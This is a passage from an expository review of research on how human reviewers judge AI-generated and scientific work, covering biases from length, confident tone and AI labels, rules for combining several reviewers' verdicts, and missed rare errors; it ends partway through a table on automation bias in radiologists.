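Some plausible biases have not appeared in tests. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) found no evidence that the reviewer who opens a discussion at the machine-learning conference ICML sways its outcome. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether reviewers stay too close to their first score. Half the researchers in the experiment saw a flawed paper and then a corrected version, while the other half saw only the corrected version. The first group's revised scores were not significantly different from the second group's scores.

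The second trial had 108 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. The ICML reviewers had also written their own reviews before the discussion, so the result does not extend to meetings where people hear a colleague's opinion before forming their own. It suggests that discussion is fairly safe once everyone has recorded an independent verdict.

### Length and confident tone

The cleanest evidence that length biases ratings comes from another part of the NeurIPS study. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. Each of 458 researchers then rated either an original or a padded review. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. They also scored higher on four separate criteria, with the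 largest increase for how well the review covered what it should, even though the padding covered nothing new.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, an influential early study of human review of model outputs, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of the same answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

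| Hidden instruction | Answers that crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors by the researchers' count but the fewest by the crowd workers'. The crowd workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, so many either did not do so or checked the wrong claims.

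The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample had about 60 answers in each style and the researchers were checking their own hypothesis. The instruction also changed more than the tone, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner test would put the same error in a confident and a hesitant version of one answer. The figures do not describe reviewers of current models because the models tested date from 2023, and current models' errors are probably rarer and harder to spot.

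Crowd workers also rated longer answers more highly, until the answers became repetitive. This was a correlation, so some of the extra length may have been useful. The padding experiment is better evidence that people reward length for its own sake, but its participants were rating reviews written by scientists, not model outputs. Formatting raises the same problem, since readers may prefer a numbered list because it looks impressive or because it makes instructions easier to follow.

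### The label "AI"

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether experts correct a machine's mistakes as readily as a person's. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list that marked every answer as right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong. Some students had four right answers and deserved 8, and others had one right answer and deserved 2. Chance decided whether the label attributed the grade to a colleague or to an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grades, which missed the fair grade by the following average number of points:

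| Proposed grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the error uncorrected when a harsh grade was labelled as coming from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the label increased the uncorrected error by 0.30 points, or 22%. It had no significant effect on how much teachers corrected lenient grades, but that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). An analysis of all the teachers together found that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

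The label on the proposed grade affects teachers less than seeing a proposed grade at all. The proposed grade was 3 points from the fair one. Even when it came from a colleague, and with the right answers marked in front of them, teachers gave grades that were 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average. Removing the word "AI" would reduce the error by only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

It is unclear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers' views of the AI's competence. But the teachers rated competence after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. An organisation's most technically confident staff may not be its most sceptical reviewers.

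The teachers judged one invented case with nothing at stake. They also had no experience with the system, whereas staff who use a tool every day may defer to it because it is usually right.

Labels also failed to make general readers more sceptical. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to Hedrih's (2026) article on the research, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. Whether the label named AI or a human expert made no difference, even though most participants believed the label. They were not looking for errors, but the result gives little reason to hope that a notice saying "drafted by AI" will make a reviewer read more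 carefully.

### Hiding the source

Hiding the source is the remedy with the best evidence in peer review. Experiments by Huber and colleagues and by Tomkins and colleagues show directly how verdicts change when reviewers cannot see who wrote a paper. Hiding the source also seems to have few drawbacks. When the Finnish Medical Journal began hiding authors' names, the share of invitations that produced a review barely changed, from 67% to 66%, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*.

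Reviewers can sometimes guess the source even when it is hidden. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. Hiding the source therefore works least well for famous authors, who gain most from being recognized.

People seem to be worse at recognising AI text. In *The great AI witch hunt*, by Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 17 experienced reviewers struggled to tell abstracts written by people from ones that AI had rewritten or generated. *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* asked three raters to identify the ChatGPT treatment plan in each of 18 pairs. Two of them got 10 and 6 right, which is consistent with guessing. The third got only one right, which would almost never happen by guessing, so this rater could evidently tell the two kinds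 of plan apart but had them the wrong way round. When the label is hidden, a reviewer like that can still act on a prejudice about AI, but will apply it to the wrong texts.

In most final checks, the reviewer knows that every draft comes from a model, so there is no source to hide. Knowing which model wrote a draft can also help the reviewer, who knows to look up the references if that model often invents them. Hiding the source makes most sense when people compare several models, or when an organisation wants to know whether its staff hold AI drafts to the same standard as human ones.

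Organisers can also hide results from reviewers. A third group in Mahoney's experiment read the introduction and methods without any results. They recommended the paper about as strongly (3.4 out of 6) as the group that saw welcome results (3.2), while the group that saw unwelcome results gave it 1.8. Reviewers of a model-written analysis could likewise approve the method before seeing its conclusions. In grading and similar tasks, they could give their own verdict before seeing the proposed one.

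### Separate scores and fixed criteria

Asking reviewers to score accuracy and style separately can raise agreement, as it did when the crowd workers rated helpfulness and safety separately, but it doesn't stop one judgement from influencing the other. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people an answer that the same model had written to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are no less accurate than usual. People still marked it as containing more factual errors, probably because a bad first impression affected their other ratings.

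The same thing happened with scientists. Padding raised all four separate scores at NeurIPS. A Nobel laureate's name raised the ratings on all six of the finance journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and the figures and tables were appropriate. In the grading experiment, teachers had a complete list of right and wrong answers, but much of the error remained.

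None of these studies compared the bias of reviewers with and without criteria, so criteria may still have helped. The wording of the criteria probably matters. A reviewer can answer "Is the response factually correct?" from a general impression, but has to look at the patient's record to answer "Does the dose match the one in the patient's record?" A form can also require the reviewer to copy the dose from the record before approving the draft.

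Having different people rate accuracy and style is safer than asking one person to rate both, though the accuracy reviewer will still notice the style. Hosking and colleagues also found that people who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores more closely tied to those errors. So if one person has to do both, it makes sense to check the facts first.

### Random order and correction for length

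When people compare two answers, the organiser should randomise which one comes first. Suppose raters choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A model whose answers always come first will win 60% of those comparisons, and randomising the order brings this down to 50%. The raters are still equally biased, but the bias no longer favours one model. The organiser can measure the bias by showing some pairs in both orders, to different raters.

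Length needs a different treatment, because it belongs to the answer. One method is to add a term for it to the formula that links rewards to choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \beta d)}}$$

Here $d$ is how much longer answer A is, in hundreds of words, and $\beta$ is how strongly each extra hundred words sways reviewers toward it. If $\beta$ is 0.4, a model whose answers are 200 words longer than a rival's will win 69% of comparisons even if its answers are no better. The correction attributes the extra wins to length and gives the two models equal rewards. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two unnamed models, introduced a correction of this kind in 2024. It covers length and formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, and length had the largest effect.

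$\beta$ is hard to estimate because longer answers sometimes win by containing something useful, and an organiser can't tell from ordinary votes whether reviewers liked the content or the length. A correction based on those votes may penalise a model for being thorough. Padding a random selection of answers, as Goldberg and colleagues did, gives a better estimate. In their experiment, padding added about 0.11 points per hundred words, though the effect may not grow steadily with length.

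Shuffling and statistical correction reduce bias in averages over many verdicts. This suits annotation, where developers want to compare models or train a reward model that doesn't favour length, but it can't correct an individual approval. If a reviewer has approved a long, confident-sounding reply with the wrong dose, no later adjustment will stop that reply from reaching the patient.

### What carries over from peer review

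Famous names and a confident tone both suggest that the writer is competent, and both seem to make readers less likely to look for faults. Hiding names, the most successful remedy in peer review, is easy because a name isn't part of the argument. Tone and length can't be hidden this way because they run through the whole text, and they are the sources of the two biases with the clearest evidence in ratings of model outputs.

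An organisation can rewrite every model-written draft in the same plain style before review, or reduce it to a list of its claims, such as the drug, the dose and the date of the appointment. This would be impractical for scientific papers. A reviewer who compares the list with the patient's record is less likely to be swayed by the draft's tone or length. However, the rewriting can lose a warning or introduce a new mistake, so someone still has to compare the list with the reply that the patient will receive. The organisation could plant the same errors in ordinary drafts and in drafts with such a list to test whether the extra step raises the catch rate enough to be worth the time.

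Prior belief is harder to deal with in both fields, because the reviewer already has it before the review starts. Mahoney's design would transfer easily. An organiser could write two versions of a policy summary with the same planted error but opposite conclusions, and see whether reviewers catch the error less often when they agree with the conclusion. If they do, the organisation can give policy summaries to people who don't care which conclusion is right, or to two people with opposite views.

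## Combining the verdicts of several reviewers

An organisation that doubts one reviewer's judgement can add more reviewers. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes and on the rule for combining their verdicts. If three reviewers each catch a third of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 70% of faults when one objection is enough to flag an output, but only 26% when a majority must object.

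### Averaging scores

If reviewers give scores, the usual rule is to average them, which partly cancels out differences in strictness and noise. The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the ICC for the average of $k$ reviewers when one reviewer's ICC is $\rho$:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The result is also the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate panels of that size. For journal referees, whose single-reviewer ICC is 0.34 according to Bornmann and colleagues, the formula gives:

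| Reviewers | ICC of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 18 | 0.90 |

The first two extra reviewers raise the ICC by 0.27, and the last eight raise it by less than 0.07. An organiser who has a target $R$ in mind can turn the formula round to find the number of reviewers:

$$k = \frac{R}{1-R} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively models draw, chose its number of raters to reach an ICC of at least 0.75. In an earlier project, 50 people had rated the creativity of 11,075 drawings. The ICC was 0.39 for a single rater and 0.84 for the average of eight ratings, the typical number per drawing. Based on cautious estimates of its own raters' reliability, *PainterBench* needed 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and eight for recognisability, and it collected 12 for both.

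The number of raters needed can vary a great deal with the task. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people rate aspects of meaning, reaching an ICC of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context but 25 to 29 in context. The researchers checked the formula by comparing the averages of separate random groups of raters, a sensible precaution for anyone with enough ratings.

Funding agencies have usually accepted reliability below 0.90. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* cites one study that found five evaluators to be the best trade-off and another that found panels most reliable with about ten members.

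Even when the average of several reviewers' scores is fairly reliable, chance can decide the outcome for borderline items. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* analysed panel members' scores at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council and estimated, after allowing for variation between members, that 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes not have been funded. An organiser can therefore save effort by starting with three reviewers and adding more only when the average falls near the cutoff.

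### One objection or a majority

A final check usually either approves or rejects a draft. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each catches one third of faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. One third is roughly the share of errors that the *BMJ* reviewers and the physicians caught.

Under an *any-objection rule*, one reviewer is enough to stop a draft. A faulty draft gets through only if all three miss the fault, so the catch rate is

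$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = 70\%$$

Under a *majority rule*, at least two of the three have to object:

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = 26\%$$

The same calculations give false-alarm rates of 27% and 3%. For 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are faulty, the results would be:

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty drafts released | Sound drafts stopped | Residual error rate |
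|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 33% | 10% | 33 | 95 | 3.8% |
| Any objection | 70% | 27% | 15 | 257 | 2.1% |
| Majority | 26% | 3% | 37 | 27 | 3.9% |

The majority of three lets more faulty drafts through than one reviewer working alone. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and that the reverse holds if each is right less than half the time. These reviewers judge 90% of sound drafts correctly but only a third of faulty ones, so voting improves their verdicts on sound drafts and worsens them on faulty ones. A majority of five would catch only 21% of the faults.

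The any-objection rule has the opposite problem. With five reviewers, it would catch 87% of faults but stop 41% of sound drafts.

An objection can instead lead to a second look, in which a colleague checks the fault the reviewer named. Comparing one suspicious dose with the patient's record is much easier than reading a whole draft for anything that might be wrong. If the colleague upholds 90% of correct objections and dismisses 80% of false alarms, the panel as a whole catches 63% of faults and stops only 5% of sound drafts. But the colleague has to look at about 290 of the 1,000 drafts.

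### When a majority helps

Majority votes work well when each reviewer is already good at the task. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often write with language models judged whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by a person or a model. Half were written by models. The readers had no training or feedback, but their majority verdict was wrong about only one article.

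| | AI-written articles caught | Human-written articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority | 99.3% | 0% |

A rule that flags an article if any reader objects could have caught at most one more AI-written article. It would have wrongly flagged between 17% and 28% of the human-written articles, depending on how often two readers flagged the same one.

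Reader 3 caught only 5 of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of another 30 that o1-pro wrote under instructions meant to disguise their origin. The majority vote was still accurate because the other four readers each caught at least 86% of both sets. If two of them had shared reader 3's weakness, the majority would have missed most of these articles. The readers' errors seem to have been close to independent. Given each reader's error rate on each set, independent errors would have led the majority to misjudge about one article, which matches the actual result.

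Majority voting helps little when each reader can barely tell AI-written articles from human-written ones. Four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of human-written ones. If five such readers judged independently, a majority vote would catch about 62% and wrongly flag 53%.

A reviewer looking for a wrong dose has a harder task than the five good readers did, because signs of AI authorship, such as favourite words and formulaic sentences, tend to run through a whole article, while a wrong dose may appear only once. The models also date from 2024, and readers may do worse with newer ones. An organisation should therefore test its reviewers with planted errors first, and adopt majority voting only if most reviewers catch well over half of them.

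### Errors that the whole panel misses

The figure of 70% for the any-objection rule assumes that a fault one reviewer has missed is no harder than usual for the next. Suppose instead that half the faults are invisible to everyone, perhaps because finding them requires a record that nobody opens, and that each reviewer catches two thirds of the rest. Each reviewer still catches one third of all faults, so individual tests would give the same result as before. But the panel catches only

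$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3\right) = 48\%$$

Adding reviewers no longer helps much:

| Reviewers, any one of whom can stop a draft | Catch rate if errors are independent | Catch rate if half the faults are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 48% |
| 5 | 87% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |

A majority of three catches 37% of the faults, more than before, because each reviewer now catches more than half of the visible ones. But no voting rule can raise the panel's catch rate above 50%.

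An organisation can find out which situation it is in by planting errors in work that several reviewers all check. Three reviewers would all miss about 15 of 50 planted errors if they make mistakes independently, and about 26 if half of the planted errors are invisible to all of them.

Averaging has the same problem. The invented reviewers who had all started to reward length had a single-reviewer ICC of 0.50. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of nine of them has an ICC of 0.90, but it correlates with real quality at only 0.67, compared with 0.95 for an equally reliable panel without the shared bias. Adding reviewers with the same bias only gives a more precise measure of the same mixture of quality and length.

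Including a reviewer who can see faults the others all miss can improve a panel. Suppose a specialist replaces one of three reviewers and catches two thirds of the faults the original three couldn't see, but none of the others. Under the any-objection rule, the panel's catch rate rises from 48% to 78%. Under majority rule it falls to 22%, because the other two can't see the faults the specialist objects to and outvote the specialist every time. A panel chosen for variety therefore needs a rule that lets one member stop a draft, at least on that member's own subject.

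### Reviewers who use scales differently

Averaging also assumes that a 7 from one reviewer means the same as a 7 from another. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a lenient reviewer who scores everything between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. If each reviews a different paper, the paper given to the lenient reviewer gets the higher score regardless of quality.

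Subtracting each reviewer's average score to correct for strictness can do harm. John Langford, programme chair of ICML in 2012, reported that "we experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful". One reason may be that conference referees read too few papers. In the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS, strictness accounts for 0.24, while the quality of the papers and reviewers' particular reactions to them account for 2.55. Averaging over four papers reduces the 2.55 to 0.64, so nearly three quarters of the variation between reviewers' averages would still reflect which papers they happened to get. The correction would then penalise papers whose reviewer received a good batch.

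For a reviewer who reads 100 randomly assigned drafts, the 2.55 shrinks to about 0.03, so subtracting the average is much safer. It still can't correct a scale that is stretched unevenly. In another of Wang and Shah's examples, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 are equivalent to a colleague's 0.1 and 0.9.

Many researchers have concluded that only the order in which each reviewer ranks the items is trustworthy. Wang and Shah prove that this throws information away, as long as each reviewer gives better items higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither has compared the items, so rankings give no information and the best anyone can do with them is to guess. Wang and Shah instead choose the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap $g$ between the scores, for example

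$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

Suppose two items are split at random between a lenient reviewer and a strict one. The lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the better item has the higher score. Otherwise the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the worse item has the higher score. Always trusting the higher score would therefore be right half the time. Trusting it more when the gap between the scores is larger would be right 54% of the time, because the gap is 0.8 when the higher score is correct and 0.4 when it is wrong.

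The gain is small, and nobody would want medical advice approved by a weighted random draw. For a final check, it is better to have every reviewer score some of the same drafts, which shows directly how their scales differ. Differences in general strictness are worth correcting, but they caused little of the disagreement at NeurIPS or among the Norwegian funders.

### Reviewers who weigh criteria differently

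Two reviewers can give a paper the same scores for novelty and technical quality and still disagree about whether to accept it. In 2013 the organisers of AAAI, an AI conference, tried to prevent this with a fixed rule. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria and were told to recommend "strong accept" if it had a 5 or 6 on one criterion and no 1s. Many reviewers ignored the rule. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that a clearly written but boring paper could qualify for "strong accept" under it.

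Noothigattu and colleagues propose using the reviews themselves to learn a single function that turns criteria scores into an overall score. A higher score on a criterion can never lower the function's result. Among functions that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the smallest total absolute difference from the overall scores that reviewers gave. The function's output then replaces each reviewer's own overall score.

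Noothigattu and colleagues chose absolute differences because these lead to medians, which are hard to manipulate. Suppose three reviewers would honestly give a paper 3, 5 and 6. The average is 4.7, but the reviewer who thinks the paper deserves a 6 can raise the average to 6 by writing 10. The median stays at 5. For a simplified setting in which all reviewers read every paper and agree on the criteria scores, the researchers prove that no other method in the family they studied resists this manipulation while also respecting unanimous verdicts and ranking a paper at least as high as one with worse scores.

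Noothigattu and colleagues tried the method on 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. The learned function differed from reviewers' own overall scores by an average of 0.47 points on a ten-point scale. The conference had accepted 79.2% of the papers the function ranked highest, so about a fifth of the programme would have changed. The researchers think their selection would have been better because it reflects the whole community's priorities, but they had no reference answers to test this.

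*No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) examines a weakness in the approach. Reviewers who are each consistent may still be inconsistent with one another. One might give a paper 8 on every criterion and 5 overall, while another gives a paper 6 on every criterion and 7 overall. Any single function that rewards higher criteria scores must contradict at least one of these overall scores.

A learned function suits annotation, where developers want one ranking of many outputs. For a final check, the organisation can state the rule directly, because the check needs far fewer distinctions than a conference does. The rule should block a reply that gives a wrong dose, however well the reply scores on tone. A median would also be a poor choice for a final check, because a lone reviewer who has found a serious fault would have as little effect on it as a lone manipulator.

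### Whether discussion helps

Panels often meet to discuss their scores before deciding. In 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues tested the value of this with two panels that each reviewed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. The panels' scores after discussion agreed with a kappa of 0.23, and the averages of their reviewers' scores from before the meetings had the same kappa. Both figures are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the discussed scores runs from 0.08 to 0.39), but the meetings did not visibly improve reliability.

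For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues filmed four panels of experienced NIH reviewers, 42 people in all, discussing applications from the same pool of 25. Three members of a panel read and scored each application before the discussion. Afterward, those three scored it again, and the rest of the panel scored it too. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

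| | Before discussion | Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within panels | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Scores became more similar within each panel but more different between panels. For one application, three of the panels started with average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and ended with 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0. Anyone who saw only one panel would have taken its growing agreement for progress.

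The evidence for the drift between panels is limited, since only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. But the recordings suggest how it could happen. Reviewers spent part of each meeting negotiating what the scores meant. In one meeting, three reviewers each gave an application a 4, and the chair remarked that this was a very good score for one with such serious problems. All three then changed to a 5, a worse score, which they might not have done under another chair.

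On NIH panels, the scores of members other than the assigned reviewers add less than their number suggests. Members who want to score outside the range announced by the assigned reviewers are expected to say so, and *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each reviewer judged separately, so it would greatly overstate the reliability of a dozen such scores.

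Real NIH panels show the same convergence. *NIH peer review* found that reviewers' scores varied considerably less after discussion than before. Only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score also changed any of their scores for the separate criteria. The others may not have updated the form, or they may have moved towards the group without changing their opinion of the application's strengths and weaknesses.

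Discussion also changes few outcomes. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. In the European Union's Marie Curie programme, Pina and colleagues found that experts' independent scores were close to the consensus they later reached.

All this evidence concerns how good a proposal is, which no fact can settle. Discussion may be more useful when one reviewer has found something the others can verify, such as an incorrect proof or a wrong dose. It therefore makes sense to keep the independent verdicts on record, use the meeting to check specific claims, and not count it as evidence when scores converge without a stated reason.

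### How annotation projects combine labels

Annotation projects often take the majority label, which gives every annotator an equal vote. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene proposed an alternative in 1979 that gives more weight to accurate annotators, even when nobody knows the correct labels. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's, and then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's catch rate and false-alarm rate, treating the current labels as correct.
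2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty.

The process stops when the numbers settle. In the second step, if an annotator has catch rate $c$ and false-alarm rate $f$, a "stop" verdict multiplies the odds that the item is faulty by $c/f$, and an "approve" multiplies them by $(1-c)/(1-f)$.

Suppose 5% of drafts are faulty, so the odds start at 1 to 19. Reviewer A catches 90% of faults with 5% false alarms, while B and C each catch 50% with 20% false alarms. If only A stops a draft, the odds become

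$$\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{0.9}{0.05} \times \frac{0.5}{0.8} \times \frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.37$$

which is a probability of 27%. If B and C stop a draft and A approves it, the probability is only 3%. A majority vote would release the riskier draft and stop the safer one.

The method assumes that annotators err independently given the truth about each item, so shared errors can make it rate accurate reviewers as inaccurate. If three reviewers judge replies by tone and a fourth checks the doses, the three will agree and the fourth will get the lowest estimated accuracy. Including planted errors with known correct labels helps prevent this. The estimated rates can also go out of date when the model changes. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, Reader 3 caught 93% of paraphrased articles by GPT-4o and then 17% of those by o1-pro.

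Other projects keep the full spread of opinions, for instance because people differ about what is offensive. This requires more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item are needed to compare models reliably. For DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item by one measure rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. An easily offended rater affects every item they rate, so the ratings contain less independent information than their number implies.

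When human ratings are expensive, developers can combine a few of them with many machine ratings. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) has a language model rate every output and people rate a random sample. If the model's ratings average 7.0 across all outputs, and people rate the sampled outputs 0.4 lower on average than the model does, the corrected average is 6.6. Because the sample is random, the correction works even if the model is biased.

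The number of human ratings depends on $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that the machine's ratings can predict. To match the precision of $n^*$ human ratings with $N$ machine ratings, Kim's formula implies that the organiser needs

$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}$$

Combining 65 human ratings with 2,000 machine ratings gives the same precision as 200 human ratings alone if the $R^2$ between human and machine ratings is 0.7. Adding more machine ratings barely reduces the number of human ratings needed for that precision, which can never fall below $n^*(1-R^2)$, where $n^*$ is the number needed without machine ratings. That minimum is 60 here, and it would be 180 if $R^2$ were only 0.1.

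Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings where the machine predicts them poorly. In one example with 500 outputs of each of two kinds, $R^2$ is 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second, and the cheapest design has people rate 33 of the first and 61 of the second. The organiser needs a pilot study to estimate $R^2$, and the method takes human ratings as the standard, so it reproduces any bias that the raters share. It also estimates only an average, so a mean rating of 6.6 for a model's replies doesn't show whether the next reply contains a wrong dose.

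### Choosing a rule by the cost of mistakes

To choose between rules, an organisation can compare the cost of a miss, $M$, with the cost of a false alarm, $F$. If a share $p$ of drafts is faulty, and a panel has a catch rate of $c$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, its mistakes cost on average

$$p(1-c)M + (1-p)fF$$

per draft. For the three independent reviewers and 1,000 drafts, the any-objection rule releases 22 fewer faulty drafts than the majority rule and stops 231 more sound ones. It is therefore cheaper if a miss costs more than about ten times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, a miss has to cost the equivalent of about an hour and three quarters, which a wrong dose surely does and a curt sentence does not.

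The any-objection rule helps less when reviewers miss the same faults. If no one on the panel can see half the faults, the rule releases only five or six fewer faulty drafts than the majority rule but still raises the same 231 extra false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 42 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the rule, and the money may be better spent on a specialist.

An organisation that can estimate the probability of a fault in each draft can use that estimate instead of counting votes. It should stop a draft when the odds that it is faulty exceed $F/M$, the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. It should therefore stop the draft that only reviewer A stopped if a miss does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the one that only B and C stopped if a miss does more than 29 times as much.

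Faults in the same draft also differ in their consequences, so one panel can use two rules. Any reviewer could block a reply over a drug dose or a missing warning, while blocking it over tone would take a majority.

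## Keeping reviewers attentive and independent

Combining verdicts only helps if each reviewer has read the draft and formed their own opinion. Both are harder when the model is good. Its faults are rare, so careful reading seldom finds one, and reviewers see its answer before they have thought of their own.

### Why people miss rare faults

The best evidence comes from *visual search*, in which people look for a target in an image, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search artificial images of luggage and varied how often a target was present. The table also includes a calculation of how many targets the volunteers would miss in 1,000 images.

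| Images with a target | Targets missed | Missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People miss fewer targets in total when targets are rarer, so a better model still leads to safer outputs. But the share they catch falls from 93% to 70%, so planted errors should be rare in a test of reviewers.

Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which readers of breast X-rays missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common.

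How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Correcting typos all day may therefore not make a reviewer any more alert to a rare error such as a wrong dose.

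Some of these misses are accidental wrong responses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many of them disappear when people can correct their last response. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that this explains misses in easy searches, but that being able to correct a response made no difference in harder ones. A short delay during which a reviewer can withdraw an approved reply is easy to add and worth having, but it can't help with a fault the reviewer never noticed.

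A larger part of the problem is that reviewers who have found nothing must decide when to stop looking, and people give up sooner when targets are rare. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, volunteers took 13.5 seconds on average to declare an image clear when 4% of images contained a target, and 22.8 seconds when extra targets raised that share to 44%.

These percentages don't apply directly to text. A weapon on an X-ray has a recognisable shape, but a wrong dose looks like a right one and sits in an equally fluent sentence, and a missing warning isn't on the page. However, a reviewer can list a text's claims and stop after checking each dose, date and source, while an X-ray search has no such natural end.

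*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older research on vigilance used brief signals, while a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. Text also stays in view, so reviewing it is more like visual search than vigilance. The tendency to stop searching early probably carries over to text, but the size of the effect there is unknown. An organisation can measure it by planting errors in 10% of one reviewer group's drafts and 1% of another's.

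### Following wrong suggestions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence suggests it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

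| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
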